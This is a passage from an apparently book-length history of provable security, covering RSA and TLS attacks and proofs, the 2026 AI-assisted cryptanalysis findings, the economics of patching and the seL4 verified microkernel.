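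If the forging program makes q queries, the solver picks the right one with probability 1/q, and this loss matters in practice. Suppose that breaking RSA at some key size takes 2⁸⁰ steps, a common estimate for 1,024 bits. A forger that takes t steps can make up to t queries, so the solver may need t repetitions of t steps each, or t² steps in total. This contradicts the estimate only if t² is below 2⁸⁰, so the proof rules out only forgers that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. A graphics card can compute 2⁴⁰ hashes in a few minutes. In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway published PSS, a slightly different scheme whose reduction loses almost nothing.

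Earlier theorists had mostly proved that an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys grow, but an engineer can't use such a proof to choose a key size. Bellare and Rogaway insisted on concrete bounds, which are formulas that a user can put numbers into.

Random oracles do not exist, so a proof that uses one is weaker evidence of security. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. These schemes were contrived, and for many years critics had no natural example. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov came closer to one by attacking a fairly standard method for proving that a computer has run a program correctly. They got the method to accept a false result for a program they had designed. Encryption and signature schemes of the kind Bellare and Rogaway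 had in mind have so far held up.

### What a bound predicted: Sweet32

A block cipher scrambles blocks of n bits under a secret key. To encrypt longer data, a user needs a mode, a rule for applying the cipher repeatedly. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. In 1997 Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues proved that if CBC uses a sound cipher, an attacker's advantage over guessing is at most roughly σ²/2ⁿ, where σ is the number of blocks encrypted under one key.

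When σ = 2³², 64-bit blocks hold about 34 gigabytes of data and the bound is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁴ = 1, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. With 128-bit blocks, the same σ is about 69 gigabytes and the bound is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. To keep the bound below one in a million, a user has to change keys after about 34 megabytes with 64-bit blocks, or about 288 million gigabytes with 128-bit blocks.

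When the guarantee is lost, a real attack becomes possible. After 2³² blocks of 64 bits, there is about a 39% chance that two ciphertext blocks are equal. If they are, the cipher's inputs were equal too, so an eavesdropper can XOR the two preceding ciphertext blocks to get the XOR of the two message blocks. Anyone who knows one of those message blocks can then work out the other.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent carried this out in 2016 and named the attack Sweet32. They targeted Triple-DES, a cipher with 64-bit blocks that many websites still accepted. A malicious web page made the victim's browser repeatedly send a request containing the secret cookie that kept the user logged in. After capturing about 785 gigabytes in less than two days, they could recover the cookie. The US standards agency NIST then limited Triple-DES to 2²⁰ blocks per key, or 8 megabytes.

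The bound had been public for 19 years, and AES, a standard cipher with 128-bit blocks, had been available for 15. Developers left the old cipher enabled for compatibility, and many treated the bound as theoretical until somebody exceeded it in a demonstration that required no newly discovered flaw.

### RSA padding and a 19-year-old attack

A worse weakness persisted because of the same reluctance. Because plain RSA is insecure, users pad a message with extra data before encrypting it. The usual format, from the 1993 standard PKCS#1 v1.5, starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the message. This format had no security proof. Web browsers used it to send servers the secret from which both sides derived the keys for a connection.

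In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use a server's error messages to decrypt RSA ciphertexts that used the PKCS #1 v1.5 padding standard. The attacker records a ciphertext c = mᵉ mod N, picks a number s, and sends the server c·sᵉ mod N, which decrypts to m·s mod N. Usually the result is badly formatted and the server returns an error. Once in tens of thousands of tries, the result starts with the bytes 0 and 2, and the server reacts differently. The attacker then knows that m·s mod N lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of m. Repeating this with different values of s leaves only one possible m after about a million queries.

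Four years earlier, Bellare and Rogaway had published an alternative called optimal asymmetric encryption padding (OAEP). The sender appends a run of zeros to the message and XORs the result with a hash of a random number r, giving X. The sender then XORs r with a hash of X, giving Y, and uses RSA to encrypt X and Y together. An attacker who changes the ciphertext without knowing its contents will almost certainly scramble everything, including the zeros, and the receiver will reject the result. The attacker learns nothing from this rejection because they could already predict it.

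OAEP needs only a few hash computations, which take almost no time compared with RSA itself. But the developers of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, kept the old padding and patched the servers. Under the 1999 version, a server that found bad padding was supposed to carry on with a random secret, so that the attacker would see no difference. The 2008 version, TLS 1.2, described OAEP as more secure against Bleichenbacher's attack but kept the old format for compatibility with earlier versions.

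The patch was hard to implement. In 2003 Czech researchers found that servers leaked similar information when they checked a version number inside the decrypted message. In 2014 a German team found differences in timing and error handling in several TLS libraries. In December 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young published *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat*. Using small variations on the 1998 attack, they found weaknesses in almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains and in products from nine suppliers. To demonstrate the attack, they signed a message with Facebook's private key.

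The switch to OAEP was delayed for reasons other than expense. It required both ends of every connection to change together, while any server owner could install a patch alone, and each patch seemed sufficient when it came out. In the end TLS never adopted OAEP, because the next version dropped RSA encryption altogether.

### TLS before and after its designers used proofs

The padding was one of several parts of TLS that attackers broke and developers patched. The proof for CBC requires every message to start with an unpredictable block. TLS 1.0 instead used the last ciphertext block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper can see. TLS 1.1 corrected this in 2006, but hardly anyone had switched by 2011, when Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo exploited the flaw in an attack called BEAST. Many experts advised websites to avoid CBC by switching to the cipher RC4. In 2013 researchers showed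 that RC4's output was biased enough to reveal repeated secrets such as cookies. The same year, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, an attack on CBC in TLS that measured tiny differences in how long a server took to reject a message.

Theorists tried to prove TLS 1.2 secure, but they had to work with the existing design. The protocol used the new connection key to encrypt the last messages of the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up that key. An attacker could use those messages to tell the key from a random one, so the protocol failed the standard definition of a secure key exchange. In 2012 Tibor Jager and colleagues proposed a different definition and proved that one version of the handshake met it. Their theorem was useful evidence, but it came four years after TLS 1.2 was standardized and 13 years after TLS 1.0.

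Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, and this time the engineers invited proofs while they could still change the design. Benjamin Dowling and colleagues analysed the handshake in early drafts in 2015. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled a later draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols and proves their absence within its model. They found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves partway through a connection would let an attacker impersonate them, and the working group changed the design. Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe wrote in 2016 that the community had found and patched flaws in earlier versions of TLS after release, but was doing this for TLS 1.3 before release.

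The final standard appeared in August 2018, after 28 drafts. It removed RSA encryption, CBC and RC4, which made both the protocol and its proofs simpler. To stay compatible with network equipment that dropped unfamiliar-looking connections, the designers disguised TLS 1.3 messages as TLS 1.2 messages. Jager and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that if a server used the same RSA key for an old protocol and the new one, an attacker might use Bleichenbacher's method on the old protocol to forge a signature for the new one.

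TLS 1.3 has had a much better security record than its predecessors, although people have had less time to find flaws in it. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack called Selfie, which applies when two parties share a secret key in advance and both can open connections. An attacker can send one party's messages back to that party, making it connect to itself. Earlier proofs had assumed that each such key belonged to one fixed client and one fixed server.

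### How proofs have failed

The Selfie attack lay outside a proof's assumptions, but some published proofs have been wrong. OAEP's 1994 proof covered attackers who request decryptions before they see the target ciphertext. Most readers believed it also covered attackers who, like Bleichenbacher, request them afterwards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not cover these attackers, and that no proof of the usual kind could do so for every function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. With some such functions, an attacker might be able to change the hidden message in a controlled way and have the altered version decrypted.

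Standards bodies had already adopted OAEP. Within months, Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues used RSA's extra structure to prove that OAEP with RSA was secure after all, although with a looser bound. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues checked a proof of this result by computer. Nobody ever turned the gap into an attack on RSA-OAEP.

OCB2, an encryption mode that both hides data and detects changes to it, was broken despite its security proof. Rogaway published the mode and its proof in 2004, and OCB2 became an international standard in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another with almost no computation. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had extended the attack to decrypting messages. Rogaway's proof relied on a component that was secure only if a scheme never combined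 two ways of calling it in a certain pattern, and OCB2 did so when it handled the last block. The versions before and after it, OCB1 and OCB3, did not have this problem.

The error had gone unnoticed for 14 years in a well-known paper by a leading specialist. This supports De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection that publishing a proof does not mean anyone has checked it carefully. It is also an argument for machine-checked proofs, since a proof assistant would have rejected the proof unless it showed that the condition held.

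Most cryptographic proofs also leave out timing, as the copying function's specification did. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover private keys by timing the operations that use them. In 2001 James Manger showed how to attack OAEP when a server reveals, through its error message or its timing, whether a decrypted number was too large. The attack needs about 1,100 queries to decrypt a message under a 1,024-bit key, roughly a thousandth of what Bleichenbacher needed against the unproved padding. Developers of verified cryptographic code have since extended proofs to cover some of these leaks.

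### Koblitz and Menezes's objections

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who had helped develop elliptic-curve cryptography, made the best-known case against relying on such proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, circulated in 2004, they objected to the name because they thought the word "proof" gave customers and engineers a false sense of certainty. A reduction proves only that one problem is at least about as hard as another.

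Koblitz and Menezes's most effective criticism concerned loose reductions. They put commonly recommended sizes into the theorem for a well-known pseudorandom bit generator and calculated that the theorem excluded only attackers who ran for far less than one processor cycle. They also discussed the RSA signature scheme whose proof loses a factor of q. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had shown in 2003 that adding one random bit to the message before hashing removes nearly all of that loss. Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that one bit could make the scheme so much safer. They thought the looseness came from the proof technique and gave no reason to change the scheme.

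Menezes found another example in 2005. Hugo Krawczyk had revised a key-exchange protocol, MQV, and published a proof for the new version. The proof seemed to make one check on incoming public keys unnecessary, so Krawczyk omitted the check to save time. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and showed that without the check an attacker could recover a user's private key. Menezes had an interest in the matter as a co-inventor of MQV, but the attack was sound and Krawczyk corrected the paper.

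Goldreich answered in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that cryptography needs rigorous analysis because intuition about what attackers can do is unreliable, and that misunderstandings of the theory are no reason to abandon it. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007. He thought that theorists and practitioners both often misread what a security theorem means for a real system and should state and read such results more carefully.

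Koblitz and Menezes were right about loose bounds, and engineers who ignore a proof's numerical bounds get little from it. But the two critics' examples are weaker evidence against proofs in general. PKCS#1 padding, which had no security proof, failed in the ordinary situation it was designed for, and kept failing for 19 years. Defects in proofs have usually been fixed by repairing the proof or slightly changing the scheme. A proof also gives critics something definite to check. Shoup and Menezes found errors in proofs by reading them, whereas Bleichenbacher had to invent a new kind of attack to break the PKCS#1 padding.

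### The 2026 findings on RSA and on hard problems

Neither side of this dispute expected AI systems to search for attacks. In September 2026 researchers forged a 1,024-bit RSA signature without factoring the key, as TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported. In November, cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria described how two AI agents had repeated the computation in less computing time. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery took 391 years of computing time on a single processor core, down from 1,380. Most of the reduction came from better code and organisation. Factoring the key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

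This attack does not break a scheme that has been proved secure or refute the assumption that factoring is hard. The attacker must first get the signing device to apply its private RSA operation to about 4 billion numbers the attacker chooses, and can decide afterwards what to forge. The proofs for PSS and similar schemes let an attacker choose messages, but the signer hashes and formats each message before applying the private operation. Antipov notes that the attack does not apply to a device that does its own hashing. It does work with PKCS#1 v1.5 signatures if the device lets the caller control at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the padded block. In 2018 Jager and colleagues proved a version of those signatures secure, but they also assumed that the signer computes the hash.

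Blind signatures are more of a concern, because the signer deliberately operates on a number that the caller has disguised. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, named Apple's and Cloudflare's privacy services as possible targets of the September attack. The usual proof for RSA blind signatures assumes that someone who obtains k signatures cannot produce k + 1. One forgery after 4 billion requests does not contradict this assumption, but it may still matter to a service.

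DeepMind's other result does concern the factoring assumption, although it changes only the estimated work that factoring takes. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had shown that an attacker can factor many RSA keys together with less work per key than one at a time. The new method would reduce the work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. According to Antipov, nobody has implemented it, and the figure comes from a mathematical model. NIST had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of at least 2,048 bits remained secure.

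Other discoveries in 2026 concerned the assumptions more directly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme whose security relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November, the company published a quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, a review panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

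In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the Internet (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld the methods, and said that NIST's new standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. Three days earlier, US agencies had confirmed that the discoveries affected systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). If an assumption turns out to be false, the proofs that depend on it are still valid, but they no longer show that a system is secure.

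Cryptographers have no proof that their assumptions are true, and trust them because many capable people have tried and failed to refute them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence has to come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny. Schell rejected similar reasoning for operating systems, where a failed search for flaws proved nothing. The reasoning is more defensible in cryptography because reductions concentrate the search on a handful of short, public problems. Thousands of products depend on these problems, and anyone who attacks one of them is testing every product that relies on it.

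The concentration also means that one discovery can affect all of them. The review panel therefore advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break each one. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually together with an older algorithm.

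## How patching became standard practice, 1995 to 2024

By the mid-1990s, a web browser could protect a payment with encryption that specialists had studied for years, but nobody had proved anything about the browser itself. Its developers tested it, released it and fixed the flaws people reported. Companies made almost all commercial software this way, and most of it worked well enough to sell.

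### Hoare's question

Hoare, one of the founders of the theory of program proofs, was puzzled that software had become so reliable without them. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he recalled that twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to expect that unreliable components would limit the size of software. Professionally written programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any of these could in principle disrupt a whole system. Yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly through wrong doses in radiation treatment.

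Hoare gave much of the credit to management. Designers had to defend their work to experienced colleagues at each stage, and the project could not move on until those colleagues were satisfied.

He also thought that software tests mainly serve to expose weak methods and weak programmers, a purpose Dijkstra overlooked when he remarked that tests never show the absence of bugs. A good factory likewise tests its products to check the production line, and when one fails, it looks for the cause instead of just fixing the product. The most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines.

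It was harder to explain why simple debugging works. Hoare compared it to swatting mosquitoes one at a time, which is useless against real mosquitoes because more keep breeding. He suggested that it works on software because a few bugs cause trouble immediately, so developers soon find and remove them, while many more hardly ever cause trouble. People use even a general-purpose program in a few stereotyped ways, and most of its possible behaviour never occurs.

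Hoare supported this with a rough calculation. In a mature system, a typical newly found error might not recur for 5,000 years. If users find 100 such errors a year, the system must contain about 500,000. Even if no correction introduced a new error, fixing each one as it turned up would take 1,000 years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. Hoare concluded that, past a certain stage, supplier and customer both do better to leave such errors alone.

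Developers also protected programs against their remaining bugs. Memory and processing had become cheap, so they could add checks for situations that should never arise. In one kind of system, they added programs that searched the main data tables and reset suspicious entries, which increased the time between crashes from hours to months. The resets occasionally lost some data. Nobody noticed this in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not have recommended the method for air traffic control.

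Research on how to reason about programs had indirectly helped millions of programmers who never wrote a proof. It had encouraged them to replace arbitrary jumps with loops and branches, to hide the inner workings of each module, and to declare data types so that a compiler could catch some mistakes.

Hoare's argument has held up well for accidental failures. Cook reread Hoare's paper about twenty years later and observed that systems had become far larger and formal methods were still uncommon. But his argument does not apply to security. A bug that ordinary use triggers once in 5,000 years is harmless until an attacker finds it, and the attacker can then trigger it on every machine in the same afternoon.

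### Why the market did not pay for security

Companies kept releasing insecure products after the Internet had exposed them to attackers, which Anderson attributed in 2001 to their incentives. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because outside developers write programs for the most popular one. Extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and switching to a competitor is expensive for customers. Such markets tend to produce one dominant firm, so a flawed product that arrives early can beat a safer one that arrives later. DEC had spent nine years on its secure kernel, and by then its customers had moved on to other machines. Anderson considered it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also made work harder for the outside developers the company needed to attract.

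Buyers could not correct this, because they could not tell how secure a product was. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price drops to $1,000.

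The same thing can happen to software. Suppose a secure program is worth $300 to a buyer and costs its developer $220 a copy, including a share of the security work, while an insecure one is worth $100 and costs $50. If half the programs on sale are secure and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $200. The secure developers lose $20 a copy and leave the market. Buyers then pay $100 for what is left, and the insecure developers still make $50 a copy. Nobody sells the secure program, although buyers who could recognise it would have paid up to $80 more than it cost to make.

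Official certificates were meant to solve this problem. The US government had carried out the Orange Book evaluations itself and relied on the results. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory, so it had a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had not performed satisfactorily in any of them. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore's later verdict that some schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than products chosen at random.

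The companies that could have prevented attacks also did not pay for most of the damage. Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Software licences similarly left users with the cost of most flaws. Users had little reason to protect strangers. Someone who would pay $100 to keep viruses off a computer might not pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

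The comparison between banks covers only a few countries, but it is persuasive because the banks used similar machines under different liability rules. The lemons argument, which is more abstract, implies that suppliers will improve their products once buyers can tell better ones from worse. Microsoft began improving its products within months of Anderson's paper.

### How repair became an industry

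In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in 14 hours through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier. Another worm, Nimda, struck in September, and the consulting firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for a different web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company then halted most work on Windows for about two months while roughly 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws, at an estimated cost of $100 million.

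Microsoft turned this effort into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory for most products in 2004. One of its designers was Steven Lipner, who had cancelled DEC's secure kernel 14 years earlier. Developers had to list the likely attacks on a design, scan the code for common mistakes, stop using dangerous functions such as strcpy, and pass a final security review, but they did not have to prove anything about the code. Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, the first version to benefit, against 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period. Microsoft was counting its own flaws, which is not ideal evidence, but the drop is large.

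Outside researchers also needed rules for reporting flaws. CERT, a response centre that the US government set up after the 1988 worm, at first kept reports private until the manufacturer had a patch, which gave the manufacturer little reason to hurry. From 1993, subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list published full details, partly to force manufacturers to act. Most of the industry settled on reporting flaws privately and publishing them after a deadline. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014.

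In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. Later, automatic updates meant that most users no longer had to do anything. Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, updated itself without requiring the user's approval. Stefan Frei and Thomas Duebendorfer found in 2009 that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within three weeks of its release, compared with 24% of Opera users, who had to install updates themselves.

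Finding flaws also became easier. In 1990 Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard utility programs on each version of Unix they tried. This was the beginning of fuzzing. Later fuzzers, such as AFL in 2013, record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and change those further. This lets them get past checks that purely random input would almost never pass. By 2023 Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

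Companies also began to pay outsiders who reported flaws in their software. Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty for a browser in 1995, and Google paid out $10 million in bounties in 2023. In 2016 the Pentagon invited the public to attack some of its websites, and the participants found 138 valid flaws. The exercise cost about $150,000, compared with $23 million for the LOCK project. A bounty gives less assurance than LOCK did, but far more organisations can afford one.

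### Whether a system runs out of flaws

The value of fixing flaws depends partly on how many a program has. Fixing 90 makes an attacker's search much harder if the program has 100, but makes almost no difference if it has 500,000.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs that patching was using up the supply of flaws in software. If it was, people should find fewer flaws in a given release as it gets older. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and dated each one by the release of the earliest version known to contain it. He found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the data exaggerated any decline, because recent flaws had not had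 time to grow old, but even the pooled data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

Rescorla went on to ask whether publishing a flaw does more good than harm. Publication leads to attacks on people who have not yet installed the patch, at a cost C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the damage only if

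p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 91%. In a program with very many flaws, the chance that two people find the same one would be far lower. Rescorla suggested putting less effort into finding flaws and more into installing patches quickly and recovering from attacks.

Readers on a cryptography mailing list disagreed with Rescorla. Ariel Waissbein told him that the real benefit comes when people learn from individual flaws and develop general solutions. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla accepted that the question needed more study. In later work, Ozment found strong anecdotal evidence that independent researchers do rediscover flaws. For example, in 2014 a Google engineer and a Finnish company separately found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption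 library OpenSSL, within about two weeks of each other. The faulty code had by then been in released versions for two years.

Better data on one system then gave a more encouraging result. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if its security was not improving, less careful projects were unlikely to do better. They traced by hand when each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of those in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

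According to the best-fitting statistical model, reports of old flaws had slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found about 68% of those flaws, leaving around 40 undiscovered. Progress was slow, since half of the old flaws found took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, so part of the decline in reports could reflect a loss of interest.

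In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both, but newly written code was not consistently safer than older code had been when it was new. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws went unrepaired for more than seven years, so recent versions are likely to contain many that nobody has found yet, and the true fall is probably smaller than it looks.

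Studies of other software have been less favourable. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no evidence that developers of Mozilla's software and two Apache web servers were running out of flaws to fix. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) examined all the software in Debian, a large Linux distribution, and found no clear decline in new discoveries, even in popular releases that receive little besides repairs. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, to seven in OpenSSL. Memory flaws, the kind that fuzzers are best at finding, did not become significantly shorter-lived after fuzzers were introduced.

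Patching can therefore make old code safer if its developers search for flaws thoroughly and for long enough, as OpenBSD's did. Most developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. The 1970s critics of penetrate-and-patch were right that repair does not end, but any who thought it achieved nothing were mistaken.

### What patching requires

Patching works only if somebody notices the flaw, preferably before an attacker does. Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory, including its private keys, without leaving a trace in ordinary logs, so nobody knows how often they used it. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, although its method probably overstates this figure.

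The victims also have to survive the failures before the repair. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a company can restore a website from a backup. But in 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had copied its background-check records on 21.5 million people, and no patch could make those records secret again. In 2017 the WannaCry worm forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

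A patch then has to reach every copy of the flaw. Programmers build most software from other people's libraries, which rely on further libraries. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) tracked flaws through Maven, the main collection of Java libraries. Every dependent library had released a version without the flaw in only 9% of cases, no matter how long its developers had been given. Physical devices can be even harder to patch. In 2017 about 465,000 Americans with Abbott pacemakers had to visit a clinic to receive a security update. Attackers also target the system that delivers patches. In 2020 some 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an official update in which Russian spies had hidden a way into their networks.

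Finally, defenders need time to write and install patches. The Slammer worm of January 2003 reached 90% of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,000 flaws in which 26% still had no patch 30 days after they became public. Attackers have also become faster. For flaws first exploited after a patch came out, the security firm Mandiant calculated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days by 2023, well before AI systems caused the 2026 surge in reported flaws.

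## The seL4 microkernel and the cost of its proof, 2004 to 2026

In 2004, a group in Sydney began another attempt to prove an operating-system kernel correct, this time including its code. The researchers worked at NICTA, an institute funded by the Australian government, and at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). They ran a pilot project that year, began the full design of their kernel, seL4, in 2005, and completed the main proof in July 2009.

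### Why the kernel is so small

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can read or change anything in the machine, so nothing protects the rest of the system from a mistake in it. Mainstream systems such as Linux put file systems, network code and device drivers in the kernel. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) estimates that these systems contain tens of millions of lines of code and, at one to three bugs per thousand lines, thousands of bugs.

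A microkernel contains only the mechanisms that cannot work outside the kernel. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, and the microkernel isolates them from one another, so a faulty driver cannot overwrite the file system's memory. A microkernel resembles the security kernel that Schell proposed in the 1970s, but it leaves the rules about who may read what to the people who build a system on it. A small kernel can still be unsafe. Heiser notes that people have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

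Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, reports on its *Proof Statistics* page that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly in 2009. The kernel provides threads, separate address spaces, message passing, delivery of hardware interrupts, and access control by capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory, and specifies what its holder may do with it. A program may not use an object without a capability for it.

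The designers kept the kernel this small partly because less privileged code means fewer places for a dangerous bug, and partly because they had to prove all of it correct. But keeping it small meant moving out everything that was easy to separate, so the functions that remained depended heavily on one another. The team could not divide the kernel into independent parts and prove them one at a time.

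### Refinement from the specification to the C code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the proof, which connects three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle:

1. The abstract specification states what each operation does, using sets, lists and trees, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. A tool generates it from a prototype that the kernel's designers wrote in Haskell, a programming language with a close resemblance to mathematics.
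3. The C code does the same work at full speed. The team translated it from the prototype by hand, so that they could optimise it.

The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, is an example of how the three differ. The abstract specification lets it choose any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification gives each priority level a queue and searches the queues from the highest level down. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

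A program refines a specification if the specification permits everything the program can do. Suppose thread A has priority 5 but is waiting for a message, while threads B and C have priority 3 and are ready to run. The abstract specification permits B, C or the idle thread to run next. The executable specification skips A and picks whichever of B and C comes first in the queue. The abstract specification permits either choice, so the executable specification refines it in this situation.

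The proof has to cover every situation. The team defined a relation R between abstract and concrete states, where R(σ, s) means that the concrete state s, with all its queues and pointers, represents the abstract state σ. They then proved that if R(σ, s) holds and the kernel moves from s to s′, the specification permits a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. So if the kernel starts in a state that matches the specification, it still matches after any number of operations. The reasoning is the same as for the copying function's loop, with a kernel call in place of each pass through the loop.

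The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The team also proved that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and always finishes each call. In the proof's model, user programs may arbitrarily change any memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as careless ones.

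### An invariant about reused memory

Most of the work went into invariants, conditions that had to hold before and after every call to the kernel. The team proved more than 150 of them, including a group that makes it safe to reuse memory.

A program that holds a capability for free memory can turn that memory into kernel objects, such as the record of a thread. The kernel arranges capabilities in a tree, where the capability for a new object descends from the capability for the memory it occupies. Before the memory can be reused, the kernel must confirm that nothing still refers to the old objects. Searching the whole system would take too long, so the kernel only checks whether the capability for that memory has any children.

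This quick check is enough because of three invariants. If an object refers to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere. Every capability for an object in that stretch of memory descends from the capability for the memory. If one object refers to another, the second also holds a reference that leads back to the first. So if the memory's capability has no children, the first two invariants imply that nothing in that memory refers to other objects, and the third then implies that no other object refers to anything there.

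The check is a single pointer comparison, but every kernel operation, even those unrelated to reusing memory, must preserve the invariants that the check relies on. Proving the invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification.

### How the designers made the kernel provable

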